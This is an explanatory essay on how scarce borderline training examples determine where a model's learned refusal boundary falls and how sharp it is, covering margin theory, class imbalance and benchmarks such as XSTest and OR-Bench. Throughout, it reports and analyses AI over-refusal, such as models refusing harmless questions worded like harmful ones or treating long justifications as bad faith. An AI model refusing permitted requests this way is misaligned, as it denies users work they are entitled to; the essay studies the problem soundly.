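# How scarce borderline training examples shape where learned safety boundaries fall

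## What a learned safety boundary is

A learned safety boundary is the line, implied by a trained model's behaviour, between the inputs it treats as allowed and those it treats as not allowed. In a chatbot, it separates requests the model answers from requests it refuses, and in a robot, it separates situations the controller will enter from situations it steers away from. The people responsible for the system usually have another line in mind, the intended boundary, which is set by a written policy, a numerical limit or human judgement. The learned boundary comes from training on examples and rarely matches the intended one exactly. The examples closest to the intended boundary strongly affect the size of the mismatch, and there are usually few of them.

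A boundary pair is two requests on the same matter with different intent. For example, one user asks how a region counts its postal votes, and another asks for messages that would frighten elderly voters in that region into staying at home. The requests share a place, an election and much of their vocabulary, but a public-sector assistant should answer the first and refuse the second. In *Safety for Whom?*, López-Ávila, García-Ferrero and colleagues (2026) built 1,539 such pairs on political topics to test a model they had trained to refuse political persuasion. One pair contains a factual question about the Australian Border Force's part in a 2020 refugee policy and an instruction to argue that the agency's enforcement was malicious. A general-purpose assistant could reasonably write that argument, and López-Ávila and colleagues accept that where to draw the line is up to whoever deploys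 the model.

If H is the set of requests the policy forbids, the ideal behaviour is a function T(x) that equals 1 (refuse) when the request x is in H and 0 (answer) otherwise. A trained model instead refuses x with some probability B(x) between 0 and 1. This is partly because language models draw each word at random from a weighted list, so the same model can refuse a request on one occasion and answer it on the next.

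Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, measured how often this happens by sending 876 harmful requests to four small open models under 20 combinations of random seed and temperature, the setting that controls how random the choice of words is. Each response was graded as a refusal, a partial answer or a full answer. Depending on the model, 18% to 28% of the requests received different verdicts across runs. Some of that variation is noise in the grading (changing the grader moved one model's figure from 27% to 32%), and most requests were consistently refused. The variation was concentrated in particular subjects. The most common verdict accounted for an average of 57% of runs on requests for copyrighted text, compared with 99% on requests about self-harm.

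Treating the policy's response as a yes or no is also a simplification. In *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) write that OpenAI traditionally trained its models either to comply fully or to refuse outright. They argue that this works badly for dual-use subjects such as biology, where a general answer may be safe but a detailed one may not. Anthropic's September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 reports that, without a system prompt, the model refused none of the benign test requests, but only 94.67% of its responses to harmful requests counted as harmless. Many of the failures were partial. In one case, the model declined to name a drug dose but then went into detail about safer injection. B(x) depends on whether the grader counts such a response as a refusal.

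### Placement, sharpness and near-threshold density

Suppose that every request had a severity score s, and that the policy demanded refusal from some threshold s* upwards. A convenient picture of the learned boundary is then an S-shaped curve:

B(s) = 1 / (1 + e^(−k(s − m)))

Here m is the severity at which the model refuses half the time, and k sets how steeply refusal rises around that point.

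Placement is where the learned boundary lies relative to the intended one, here the position of m relative to s*. If m is lower than s*, the model is too cautious and refuses requests it should answer, which is over-refusal. If m is higher, the model is too permissive and answers requests that the policy forbids. Sharpness is how quickly behaviour changes from allowing to refusing as an input crosses the boundary. At the midpoint of the curve, the refusal probability rises at a rate of k/4 per unit of severity. A model can get just one of these wrong, either by switching abruptly at the wrong severity or by having its midpoint in the right place but behaving erratically over a wide band around it.

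Both quantities appear in *Do Language Models Know When They'll Refuse?* (Gondil, 2026), which tested four large models on requests written at five levels of harm. The models refused 0.3% of the requests labelled "borderline" and 57% of those one level up, labelled "likely harmful". The halfway point, where they would refuse half the requests, therefore lay near the "likely harmful" level. Whether that is too permissive depends on the level at which a model ought to start refusing.

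Gondil also found almost no requests with a refusal rate between 40% and 60%, and concluded that the models switch fairly sharply. But he tried each request in only about three wordings, so nearly every refusal rate had to be zero, a third, two thirds or one, and few requests would have fallen in the middle band whatever the models did. The number of requests that a model refused in some wordings but not others is more informative. It was 32 to 38 out of 300 for the two Claude models and 75 for GPT-5.2. *How Semantically Stable Are LLM Refusals?* (2025) points out that ordinary tests of over-refusal score each prompt alone, so they measure how often a model refuses but not whether a harmless rewording would reverse a refusal.

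Near-threshold density is the share of training examples, per unit of distance, that lie close to the intended boundary. For example, if 10,000 training requests have severity scores from 0 to 100, the policy threshold is 50, and 80 requests score between 45 and 55, the density around the threshold is 80/10,000 spread over 10 points, or 0.0008 per point. An even spread of scores would give 0.01, more than twelve times as much. The other 9,920 examples may teach the model a great deal about weather questions and bomb recipes but still leave many possible positions for the boundary.

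### Three meanings of "borderline"

All of this presupposes a way of measuring distance from the line. Researchers use at least three, often under the same word.

A request can be borderline in true severity, meaning that the harm it could do is close to the amount at which the policy says to stop. Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) tried to measure this directly in *PluriHarms*. They had a language model write eleven versions of each of 5,692 seed requests, graded from benign to unambiguously harmful. They then selected 150 requests, mostly from the middle of the range, and had 100 people rate every one from 0 to 100. The raters were divided, for example, over a question about which objects the academic literature most often documents in self-harm incidents. The intended grades and the human ratings correlated at 0.59, so the grades are only a rough guide to which requests people will find borderline.

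Other studies use closeness to mean similarity in wording, not in severity. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) gives the example "How to kill a python process", which is a question about stopping a computer program. This is a surface-dangerous benign request, meaning a clearly harmless request worded like a harmful one. López-Ávila and colleagues sort such requests into 18 types, including figurative language, historical events and crimes in fiction.

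Long justifications, like alarming vocabulary, can lead a model to refuse harmless questions. Anthropic's February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6 reports results on a harder set of benign prompts, which added academic framing and long justifications to harmless questions. The older Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused 8.50% of these prompts, while Opus 4.6 refused 0.04%. Sonnet 4.5 refused only 0.04% of the English prompts in the standard benign set. The two sets contain different questions, so that comparison is loose, but Anthropic traced Sonnet 4.5's refusals on the harder set to the elaborate justifications, which the model tended to treat as a sign of bad faith.

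The remaining meaning is closeness inside the model. A neural network turns each request into long lists of numbers, called hidden states, and researchers can look for a region in the space of these states where the model switches from answering to refusing. In *Understanding and Mitigating Overrefusal in LLMs*, Pan, Tong and colleagues (2025) projected the hidden state at the end of each prompt onto two dimensions. Prompts representing over-refusal often lay between the benign and harmful clusters. But many of the 80,000 prompts in OR-Bench, a collection of harmless machine-written requests designed to look toxic, fell among the plainly benign ones, and models seldom refused them. A prompt can therefore be worded like a harmful request without being near harmful requests in the model's hidden states.

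Two other studies link mistakes to closeness in a model's internal representations. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) removes the overtly harmful words from harmful training requests. The remaining phrasing can act as a refusal trigger, and the benign queries that models refused lay closer to such triggers than the ones they accepted. *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (2026) measures each prompt's distance from a classifier's decision threshold before and after an intervention that changes refusals. Harmful prompts that the models still answered lay closer to the threshold than those the intervention corrected, and harmless prompts that the models newly refused lay closer than those they kept answering. These results are partly to be expected, since any classifier makes most of its mistakes where its scores are least decisive. They locate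 the learned boundary of one model at one stage of its training, which may differ from the intended boundary.

So what a study can show depends on which sense of "borderline" it uses. Training on more prompts like the python question can show whether a model stops reacting to alarming words, but not how it will treat the question about self-harm literature. Boundary pairs need a similar check. López-Ávila and colleagues set their generator to make 40% of pairs clear, 40% borderline and 20% mixed, so a good average over these pairs partly reflects the easy ones. In the strict sense, a borderline example is a training example close in severity to the intended boundary, on either side of it.

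### Why borderline examples are scarce

Most chatbot requests are nowhere near a safety boundary. When safety filters on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 fire, an older model takes over the conversation. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* quotes early company data in which more than 95% of sessions had no such handover. The figure is only a rough guide, since it counts what one set of filters caught. But those filters seemed quite sensitive, which suggests that even broad filters catch little of ordinary traffic. A developer who samples conversations at random will therefore mostly label ordinary requests, such as those about recipes and spreadsheets.

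Developers get their harmful examples elsewhere, largely from red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke bad behaviour. These testers tend to write plainly bad requests. Li and colleagues argue that safety datasets over-sample unambiguous extremes and neglect borderline cases, where systems are most likely to fail. Tests have also favoured clear cases. Anthropic describes its standard single-message tests as nearly saturated. Opus 4.6 gave harmless responses to 99.64% of the violating requests and refused 0.68% of the benign ones. Such scores can show that a new model has got worse, but they reveal little about how it handles borderline requests.

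Preparing training data can make borderline examples even scarcer. When López-Ávila and colleagues gave their model one attempt at producing a refusal for each harmful prompt, 19.88% of the prompts yielded no usable refusal. A pipeline that drops these prompts may be dropping the hardest cases, though nobody has shown that all the failed prompts were borderline.

Operators keep robots and vehicles well inside their limits, so their logs contain mostly uneventful running, an occasional failure, and little in between. *Model-Based Proactive Cost Generation for Learning Safe Policies Offline* (2026) considers the extreme case of a dataset with no unsafe samples. It also describes a problem with labels. A function h(s) could in principle measure how far a state s is from violating the constraint, with values above zero counting as unsafe, but engineers often have only a flag that equals 1 for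 a violation and 0 for everything else. A robot arm that passes a centimetre from someone's head then gets the same 0 as an arm at rest, so the log may contain near-misses that aren't labelled as such.

### Three settings

Developers usually give a language model its boundary through refusal training. In supervised fine-tuning, they pair forbidden requests with refusals and other requests with helpful responses, then adjust the model's weights to make those responses more probable. In preference training, they supply two responses to the same request and a judgement of which is better. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a separate scoring model on these judgements and then optimises the language model against its scores, while direct preference optimisation (DPO) adjusts the language model on the pairs directly. Developers don't program the boundary explicitly in any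 of these methods, so for a request unlike any in the training set, B(x) is whatever the adjusted weights produce.

In active learning, the learner chooses which examples to label. It trains on a small labelled set, then selects items from a large unlabelled pool whose labels are likely to be most useful, often those it is least certain about. A person labels them, the learner retrains, and the cycle repeats. For the same labelling budget, this can yield many more examples near the threshold than random sampling. It works less well when the learned boundary is in the wrong place, because the learner's uncertainty clusters around that boundary, while the useful examples lie around the intended one.

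In offline safe reinforcement learning, a controller repeatedly observes a state (such as a car's position and speed) and takes an action. It receives a reward for progress and incurs a cost when something unsafe happens. The rule that turns states into actions is called its policy, which is different from a chatbot developer's written policy. "Offline" means that the learner has only a fixed set of recorded steps generated by an earlier policy and cannot try out actions itself. *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance* (2026) sets out a standard form of the task, which is to earn as much reward as possible while keeping the expected total cost at or below a limit κ and staying close to the policy that generated the data. The last condition is included because the data contain little information about actions that the earlier policy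 never took.

With κ above zero, the boundary works like a budget. *Beyond Hard Constraints* (2026) subtracts each cost from the amount still available, so an action that is acceptable early in an episode may be unacceptable later. With κ at zero, the policy may never violate the constraint, and the relevant boundary comes before the violation itself. It separates feasible states, from which some policy can avoid every future violation, from states where a violation is unavoidable. A car doing 100 kilometres an hour, ten metres short of a wall that blocks the whole road, is already outside the feasible states even though it has not yet hit the wall.

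## Where a learner puts the boundary when examples near it are few

Suppose again that a single severity score, now running from 0 to 1, determines whether each case is benign or harmful, and call the policy's threshold t. The learner is given the scores and labels but not t. No training examples fall between the most severe benign example and the least severe harmful one, so every threshold in that gap fits the training data perfectly.

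The width of the gap depends on p(t), the density of examples near the threshold t. With n examples, a short interval of width w next to t contains about n·p(t)·w of them. The nearest example on each side is therefore 1/(n·p(t)) away on average, and the gap averages 2/(n·p(t)). If the learner puts its boundary at the midpoint, the boundary's error is half the difference between the two distances, which averages 1/(2·n·p(t)).

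With 1,000 examples spread evenly over the range, the gap averages 0.002 and the midpoint is off by 0.0005 on average. If t is 0.6 and only 10 of the 1,000 examples fall between 0.4 and 0.8, the density there is 0.025, so the gap averages 0.08 and the error averages 0.02, both forty times as large. In about one training set in twenty, the error would exceed 0.06. Adding ten more examples between 0.4 and 0.8 would halve the average error, but adding 10,000 at severity 0.1 would not change it.

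The midpoint is a realistic choice. Chaudhuri, Ahuja and colleagues (2022) point out in *Why does Throwing Away Data Improve Worst-Group Error?* that a maximum-margin classifier puts its boundary exactly there in one dimension, because it keeps the boundary as far as possible from the nearest example of either class. MIT's *Growing or Compressing Datasets*, a lecture on data selection, gives the same 1/n rate for examples chosen at random for labeling, and a far faster rate for a learner that picks its examples by binary search.

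Real classifiers use many features, but they often end by comparing one score with a threshold. For each class, the method in *Improved Algorithm for Deep Active Learning under Imbalance via Optimal Separation* (2023) sorts the unlabelled examples by a score from the network and looks for the cut-off that best separates that class from the rest. The arithmetic above also applies to such a list, but "near" then means near in the network's score, which may differ from true severity.

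### Data that stop short on one side

So far the examples have thinned out equally on both sides of t, which makes the midpoint as likely to be too high as too low. Suppose instead that the benign examples stop at 0.2, the harmful ones start at 0.62, and t is still 0.6. The midpoint is then 0.41, so the learner makes no mistakes on its training data but refuses every benign request from 0.41 up to 0.6.

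Adding one benign example at 0.55 would move the midpoint to 0.585 and remove most of the over-refusal. Adding a harmful example at 0.61 would instead move the midpoint to 0.405, slightly worse than adding nothing, even though 0.61 is closer to the threshold than 0.55. Here, a borderline example improves the boundary only if it comes from the side whose existing examples are far from the threshold.

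The opposite mistake happens in the same way. If benign examples run up to 0.58 and harmful ones start at 0.9, the model puts the boundary at the midpoint, 0.74, and answers harmful requests from 0.6 to 0.74. If the benign examples stop at 0.3 instead, the midpoint is 0.6, which is right by accident. A well-placed boundary therefore doesn't prove that the training data were dense around it.

More generally, write p_b for the density of benign examples just below t and p_h for the density of harmful ones just above it. The midpoint then lands on average at

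t + ½ · [1/(n·p_h) − 1/(n·p_b)]

On average, the model is too permissive if harmful examples are scarcer than benign ones near t, and too cautious if benign examples are scarcer.

### What fixes the slope

The S-shaped curve from the previous section has a midpoint m and a slope k. Logistic regression, the standard way to fit such a curve, finds the m and k that make the training labels most probable. When a gap separates the classes, there is no best k, because with m anywhere inside the gap, increasing k always brings every example's predicted probability closer to its label.

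In the one-sided example, with m at 0.41, a slope of 20 gives a refusal probability of 1.5% for the nearest benign example and 98.5% for the nearest harmful one. A slope of 40 gives 0.02% and 99.98%. Both curves classify every training example correctly. But the band over which refusal probability rises from 10% to 90% is 0.22 wide at the lower slope and 0.11 wide at the higher one, and neither band contains any training examples that could show which slope is right.

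The training procedure instead determines how steeply the model's output changes at the boundary. Gradient descent repeatedly adjusts a model's weights in the direction that reduces its training loss fastest. In *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017) proved that on separable data the weights grow without limit, roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the number of steps. Going from a thousand steps to a million would therefore only about double them. A developer who stops early, or who adds a penalty on large weights (regularisation), ends up with a finite slope. That slope reflects the stopping time or the penalty, and is little evidence of how abruptly the policy changes from allowing to forbidding.

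The labels overlap when requests of similar severity carry different labels, which can happen because annotators disagree or because the severity score leaves out something relevant. A very steep curve would then assign high probability to the wrong label for some examples, so the data determine a finite best slope.

The data also determine m, but examples near m are much more informative than distant ones. The information an example carries about m is proportional to B(1 − B), where B is the refusal probability at that example's severity. This product is largest when B is one half. At a slope of 20, it is about 0.197 for an example 0.05 from m and about 0.0025 for one 0.3 away, so the closer example carries about 80 times as much information. If the slope were known, a hundred examples at a distance of 0.05 would give an estimate of m with a standard error of about 0.011, and it would take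 roughly 8,000 examples at 0.3 to do as well.

The most useful examples for estimating the slope k lie slightly further from the midpoint m. An example's information about k is proportional to (s − m)² · B(1 − B), which is zero at the midpoint. At a slope of 20, it peaks about 0.12 to either side, where the model refuses 8% or 92% of the time. So a developer who collects only the most evenly balanced cases would learn where the boundary is but little about how sharp it should be.

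### From one axis to many

With many features, the boundary is a surface. In the simplest case it is flat, and the learner has to choose both its direction and its position. Soudry and colleagues proved that gradient descent on separable data gradually turns a linear classifier towards the maximum-margin direction, even though the training objective doesn't explicitly include margins.

Each example's pull on the weights shrinks exponentially as the classifier becomes more confident about it. Suppose one example lies at distance 1 from the boundary and another at distance 3, and the weights have grown to a scale of 5. Their pulls are then roughly e^(−5) and e^(−15), so the nearer example pulls about 22,000 times as hard. Late in training, only the nearest examples, called support vectors, still have a noticeable effect. This is the many-dimensional version of the midpoint rule, in which 10,000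 extra examples far from the threshold made no difference.

The theorem has practical limits. Training approaches the maximum-margin direction very slowly, since the remaining distance shrinks only as one over the logarithm of the number of steps. If training stops earlier, the boundary still depends partly on the bulk of the data. Soudry and colleagues also note that a fixed amount of regularisation generally leads to a different solution, and that the Adam optimiser, which adapts its step sizes, changes which solution training favours. Developers commonly train language models with Adam or a variant of it. *Position* (2026) describes how Lyu and Li extended the result to a class of deep networks and saw margins keep growing on small image datasets after training error had reached zero. The maximum margin is therefore a sensible first guess for where a refusal boundary will go, but not a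 precise prediction.

Training examples have more boundary to cover when the right threshold differs between subjects. If there are 20 subjects, from medication to lock-picking, and only ten borderline examples, at least ten subjects have none, and the model has to extrapolate from the others. García and Petersen (2025) observe in *Minimax learning rates for estimating binary classifiers under margin conditions* that many decision boundaries are equally valid where there are no data between the classes.

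### Cues that are easy to learn

The boundary a network learns, out of all the valid ones, depends partly on which features are easiest for it to use. Suppose there are two features, alarming wording and actual harm, each scored 0 or 1. In a training set of clear cases, the two scores always agree, with benign requests at (0, 0) and harmful ones at (1, 1). The maximum-margin boundary is then the diagonal where the two scores add up to 1. The question about killing a Python process, at (1, 0), lies exactly on it.

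Adding that one question to the training data with a benign label rotates the maximum-margin boundary to "harm = 0.5", so wording no longer affects the classification. The new boundary also correctly classifies the opposite kind of case, a harmful request in polite language. In this small example, no number of additional clear cases could have produced this boundary.

Neural networks may rely on the simplest cue alone rather than compromise between cues. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (2020) reports experiments on artificial datasets containing one simple feature and several complex ones. A feature counted as simpler if a classifier needed fewer straight pieces to use it well. Networks ranked positive examples above negative ones no better than chance when the simple feature was scrambled, but their ranking stayed perfect when all the complex features were scrambled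 instead. This held for several network types, and adding more complex features did not reduce the reliance on the simple one.

In the two-cue example, a network that behaved like this would put its boundary at "wording = 0.5" if wording were a simpler cue than harm. It would get every clear case right, but it would refuse the Python question and answer the polite harmful request. Whether language models learn refusal cues this way is an empirical question, covered in a later section. The original experiments used features built to differ in simplicity, and *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* (Morwani, Batra and colleagues, 2023) defined the idea rigorously but established it only for networks with one hidden layer.

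Balancing the data doesn't necessarily fix the problem. *Simplicity Bias Leads to Amplified Performance Disparities* (2022) argues that a bias toward simple functions can widen performance gaps between groups even when the groups are equally represented and there is no obvious shortcut, because some groups are harder to learn than others. This suggests that a model trained on equal numbers of benign and harmful requests may still draw the refusal boundary well on simple subjects and badly on complicated ones.

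### When one class is much larger

Unequal class sizes can shift the boundary even when the learner uses the right feature. In *Handling Inter-class and Intra-class Imbalance in Class-imbalanced Learning*, Liu, Wei and colleagues (2021) give a small worked example with 15 points drawn from one bell curve and 3 from another, the centres four standard deviations apart. The best boundary is halfway between the centres. The maximum-margin boundary was 0.706 standard deviations from this midpoint, towards the smaller class.

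The boundary shifts towards the smaller class because a sample of 15 points is more likely than a sample of 3 to include one far out towards the other class, and such points set the margin. Liu and colleagues then discarded points from the larger class at random until three remained in each, which cut the shift from 0.706 to an average of 0.283 over ten repeats. The 0.706 comes from a single, rather unlucky sample. Over many samples of 15 and 3, the average shift would be about 0.44.

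Chaudhuri and colleagues show that this effect depends on the tails of the data. When the classes are bell-shaped, the larger class keeps producing more extreme examples as it grows, and discarding some of its examples restores the symmetry. When the classes have hard edges, both soon fill the space within them, and discarding data makes no difference.

When labellers apply a policy threshold t without exception, it is a hard edge, and the class totals matter less than how densely each class covers the area next to t. A training set with 99 benign requests for every harmful one can still produce a well-placed boundary if enough of its harmful requests are borderline. If harmful examples near t are a quarter as common as benign ones, the nearest harmful example will on average be four times as far from t as the nearest benign one, so the boundary should leave four fifths of the gap between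 them on the harmful side.

High-dimensional features put the smaller class at a further disadvantage. In *A statistical theory of overfitting for imbalanced classification*, Lyu, Zhou and Zhong (2025) generated 10,000 examples with 4,000 features each, 15% of them from the smaller class. With so many features, a linear classifier could separate the training data perfectly, although the two classes overlapped on new data. It did this by pushing more than half of the smaller class's training examples out to the edge of the margin, and its accuracy on new examples fell much more for that class. Lyu and colleagues found a similar pattern in film reviews converted into 768 features with BERT, an early language model, when only 2% of the training reviews were negative.

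A common remedy is margin rebalancing, which requires a wider margin on the side of the smaller class. Lyu and colleagues prove that for a linear classifier on separable data, this changes only the intercept, so the boundary shifts without rotating. Rebalancing can therefore correct over-refusal caused by imbalance, but it can't fix a boundary that depends on wording when it should depend on harm. Their simulations also show that imbalance makes the classifier's probability estimates less reliable, even with the best choice of rebalancing.

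Theorists disagree about which class should get the wider margin. *Balancing the Scales* (2025) derives a rule for separable data that gives it to the larger class, while Lyu and colleagues recommend giving it to the smaller one. Their recommendation is meant to minimise the average of the two classes' error rates in a specific bell-curve model, so it may not hold elsewhere. On a single axis with a hard threshold, the argument above supports it as long as the smaller class is also the sparser one near t. But class counts alone aren't enough to set the margins. In the one-sided example, putting the boundary at 0.6 requires a margin of 0.4 on the benign side and 0.02 on the harmful side, and no one could choose that 20 to 1 ratio without already knowing t.

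### Low average error, badly placed boundary

Mammen and Tsybakov (1999) showed in *Smooth Discrimination Analysis* that a classifier's error can approach the best achievable level unusually fast if few cases are close calls. This seems to contradict much of the above, since by that reasoning a shortage of borderline data should make learning easier.

Audibert and Tsybakov (2007), in *Fast learning rates for plug-in classifiers*, state the condition compactly. Let η(x) be the probability that a case x belongs to the harmful class, so that a case with η(x) = ½ is a coin toss. The margin condition requires that, for some constants C and α and every u > 0,

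P(0 < |η(X) − ½| ≤ u) ≤ C · u^α

The larger α is, the fewer cases have η close to 1/2. When η is within a small distance δ of 1/2, deciding the case wrongly raises the probability of error by at most 2δ. Such cases make up at most C·δ^α of the data, so together they add at most 2C·δ^(1+α) to the error rate. With C = 1 and δ = 0.1, that is 0.02 when α is 1 and 0.0002 when α is 3. The learner decides the remaining cases wrongly only if its estimate of η is off by more than δ, which quickly becomes unlikely as data accumulate.

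This condition concerns uncertain labels rather than scarce examples. Tsybakov (2004), in *Optimal Aggregation of Classifiers in Statistical Learning*, explains that in one dimension the best case is a jump in η at the boundary and the worst is a plateau around one half. If labellers apply a policy without exception, η jumps at the boundary no matter how many examples lie near it.

García and Petersen use a version that more closely matches the density of data near the threshold. They assume noise-free labels and require the share of data within distance ε of the boundary to be at most C·ε^γ. An even spread of data corresponds to γ = 1, and higher values mean that the data thin out towards the boundary. For boundaries in d dimensions that don't rise or fall too steeply, the best achievable worst-case error then shrinks with the number of examples n roughly as n^(−γ/(γ + d − 1)). The average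 error therefore falls faster when data near the boundary are scarcer. With ten features, halving the error takes about a thousand times as much data when γ = 1, but four times as much when γ = 9.

The two worked examples from the start of this section show why there is no contradiction. With evenly spread data, the boundary was off by 0.0005 and the density there was 1, so a new request from the same source had a 0.0005 chance of falling in the misplaced strip. With sparse data, the boundary was off by 0.02 but the density was only 0.025, so the chance was again 0.0005. In general, the strip widens in proportion as the density falls, so the density cancels and the chance is 1/(2n). A test set of 1,000 requests from the same source would average 0.5 mistakes in either case, so it could not reveal that one boundary is forty times further off than the other.

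Mammen and Tsybakov gave one rate at which the excess error shrinks and a slower one for the size of the region that ends up on the wrong side of the boundary. When α is 1 and the boundary has a very simple shape, these rates approach n^(−2/3) and n^(−1/3). A thousand times more data would cut the excess error a hundredfold, but the misplaced region only tenfold.

Some of the fast rates also depend on assumptions that sparse borderline data would break. Audibert and Tsybakov obtain their fastest rates by assuming that the data density stays above a fixed minimum wherever there are data. Their guarantee doesn't extend to regions without data. *Explaining the Success of Nearest Neighbor Methods in Prediction* (2025) gives the intuition that if points seldom land near the boundary, a method that estimates the boundary well should make few mistakes. But the boundary becomes difficult to estimate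 well when there are few examples near it.

The average error stays low only while new requests resemble the training data. If q(t) is the density of requests near the threshold in deployment, the expected error rate becomes q(t)/(2·n·p(t)), so it grows with the ratio of deployment density to training density. Suppose a developer trains on the sparse dataset, where 1% of examples fall between 0.4 and 0.8, and sells the model to a pharmacy chain whose customers send 30% of their requests in that range. The error rate rises thirtyfold, from 0.05% to 1.5%. In the one-sided example, the model makes no errors on data like its training set, but it would wrongly refuse 19% of requests in deployment if they were spread evenly over the whole range.

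The ratio can also vary between subjects within one deployment. *A general condition for fast rates in multi-group learning* (2026) states the margin condition separately for each group of cases, with its own constant and exponent. A developer could treat subjects such as medication, elections and copyright as groups. A model trained on many borderline examples about medication and none about copyright may have a low overall error rate, but its boundary would still be badly placed for users who ask mostly about copyright.

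## Measuring where a boundary falls and how sharp it is

A random sample of requests rarely exposes a misplaced boundary, so a tester has to deliberately choose prompts from both sides of the intended line. The test needs both because a model that refused everything would score 100% on harmful prompts alone, and a model that answered everything would score 100% on benign prompts alone.

### Testing both sides

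*XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) is a small test that covers both sides of the boundary. It has 250 safe questions, 25 for each of ten ways a harmless request can resemble a dangerous one, such as words with two meanings, figures of speech and violence in video games. It also has 200 unsafe counterparts, written by changing as few words as possible. For example, a question about killing a Python process became one about killing a person.

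Results on either the safe or the unsafe questions would be misleading on their own. Llama 2 with its original system prompt (standing instructions a developer places before the conversation) fully refused 99.5% of the unsafe questions, but also 38% of the safe ones. An early Mistral 7B model with no system prompt fully refused 0.8% of the safe questions, but only 23.5% of the unsafe ones.

XSTest consists of short, single questions in English. Each is clearly safe or clearly unsafe, so the test shows whether alarming words mislead a model but doesn't measure where the model starts refusing as severity rises. Röttger and colleagues also warn that a poor score reveals a specific weakness, but a good one doesn't prove general strength.

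Cui, Chiang and colleagues (2024) automated the writing of borderline prompts for *OR-Bench*. They had Mixtral 8x7B, an open model with few safety restrictions, generate 2,000 harmful prompts in each of ten categories. After removing duplicates, they had it rewrite each prompt as five that look dangerous but should be safe. Three other models then voted on whether each rewrite was harmless. The resulting benchmark has 80,000 supposedly benign prompts, plus 600 toxic ones to test whether models still refuse harmful requests. A hard subset contains about 1,000 of the benign prompts, each refused by at least three leading models.

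Some of the "benign" prompts are probably harmful. When Cui and colleagues compared the vote with expert labels, they found that the vote had accepted 16% of the toxic prompts. They estimate that if a tenth of the rewrites were toxic, 1.8% of the accepted prompts would be toxic, or about 1,400 of the 80,000. A model that rightly refuses these prompts loses marks. The toxic share is likely to be higher in the hard subset, because its prompts were selected for being refused by models. This selection also inflates refusal rates. Claude 2.1 refused 73% of the full set and 99.8% of the hard subset.

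Across the 32 models that Cui and colleagues tested, refusal rates on toxic and safe prompts had a rank correlation of 0.89. Successive versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo show the same trade-off. Refusals on the hard subset of safe prompts fell from 57.4% to 12.7%, but the last version refused only 62% of the toxic prompts. The model's boundary had moved, but the two rates don't directly show whether it had become better at telling toxic prompts from safe ones.

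### Separating discrimination from caution

Signal detection theory splits the two rates into a measure of discrimination and a measure of caution. Let H now stand for the refusal rate on harmful prompts and F for the refusal rate on benign ones. Discriminability (d′) and criterion (c) are then

d′ = Φ⁻¹(H) − Φ⁻¹(F)

c = −½[Φ⁻¹(H) + Φ⁻¹(F)]

The function Φ⁻¹ converts a rate into a position on the standard bell curve, so 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 16% becomes about −1. A higher d′ means the model separates harmful from benign prompts better, whatever its overall caution. A lower c means it refuses more readily.

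Suppose model A refuses 95% of harmful prompts and 40% of benign ones, while model B refuses 80% and 15%.

| Model | H | F | Φ⁻¹(H) | Φ⁻¹(F) | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 95% | 40% | 1.645 | −0.253 | 1.90 | −0.70 |
| B | 80% | 15% | 0.842 | −1.036 | 1.88 | 0.10 |

A and B have almost the same d′, so they separate harmful from harmless prompts about equally well and differ mainly in where they place the boundary. With equal numbers of each kind of prompt, A makes mistakes on 22.5% of them and B on 17.5%, and the difference in placement accounts for nearly all of that gap. If A's developer made it less cautious without changing its d′, until c reached 0.10, A would refuse about 80% of harmful prompts and 15% of harmless ones, just like B.

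Rates of 0 or 1 would make these formulas infinite. The usual correction adds half a refusal to each count and one prompt to each total, so 20 refusals out of 20 become 20.5/21. This caps d′ at a value that depends on the size of the test. A flawless model scores 3.57 on 8 harmful and 20 benign prompts, but 6.02 on 600 harmful and 250 benign prompts. High scores from tests of different sizes are therefore not comparable.

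d′ is only a proxy for sharpness because it also depends on how far apart the test prompts are. Suppose the refusal probability at severity s is Φ(κ(s − m)), a close relative of the S-shaped curve used earlier, with midpoint m and steepness κ. If every benign prompt has severity s_b and every harmful one s_h, then

d′ = κ(s_h − s_b)

c = κ(m − ½(s_b + s_h))

With κ at 10, the same model gets a d′ of 6 on prompts at 0.2 and 0.8, but a d′ of 1 on prompts at 0.45 and 0.55. A tester who compares recipes with bomb plans will get a high d′ even from a blurred boundary. The second formula measures the boundary's placement from the halfway point between the two groups of prompts, so c = 0 means the boundary is in the right place only if that halfway point matches the policy's threshold.

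A misplaced boundary can also lower d′ when a test contains a range of severities. In the one-sided example from the previous section, the boundary at 0.41 was perfectly sharp, but it would refuse about 32% of benign requests whose severities were spread evenly up to the threshold of 0.6. The formula would count these refusals partly as poor discrimination.

### What system prompts change

Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026), in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, used these measures to test how system prompts affect refusals. They wrote 72 system prompts, with three wordings for each combination of eight priorities (such as answering directly, refusing unsafe requests or asking for clarification) and three levels of clarity. They tested these prompts on 13 models while keeping the users' requests fixed. The ten open models received 600 harmful and 250 benign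 requests from XSTest and HarmBench, a collection of harmful prompts. To save money, they gave the three frontier models only 28 to 30 XSTest requests.

The priority in the system prompt explained 28.6% of the variation in c that the other factors left unexplained, but only 8.0% of the corresponding variation in d′. Average c was 0.302 with prompts that told the model to refuse unsafe requests and 0.553 with prompts that told it to answer directly, and it was higher with the second kind of prompt in all 13 models. A model with the average d′ of about 2.37 would refuse 81% of harmful and 7% of benign requests at the lower c, and 74% and 4% at the higher c.

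Clearer instructions also made models more cautious. Average c fell from 0.506 with vague prompts to 0.435 with explicit ones, and to 0.363 when the prompt also said what to do in doubtful cases. d′ barely changed (2.36, 2.35 and 2.41, respectively). When Gupta and Tanwisuth restricted all 13 models to the same 28 requests, system prompts still affected c more than d′.

Their d′, however, measures explicit refusal, not whether the model recognises harm. If the model declines a dangerous request and offers a safe alternative, the reply counts as a non-refusal, just as full compliance does. This may partly explain why prompts that encouraged clarifying questions had a lower average d′ (2.28) than those that encouraged direct answers (2.46).

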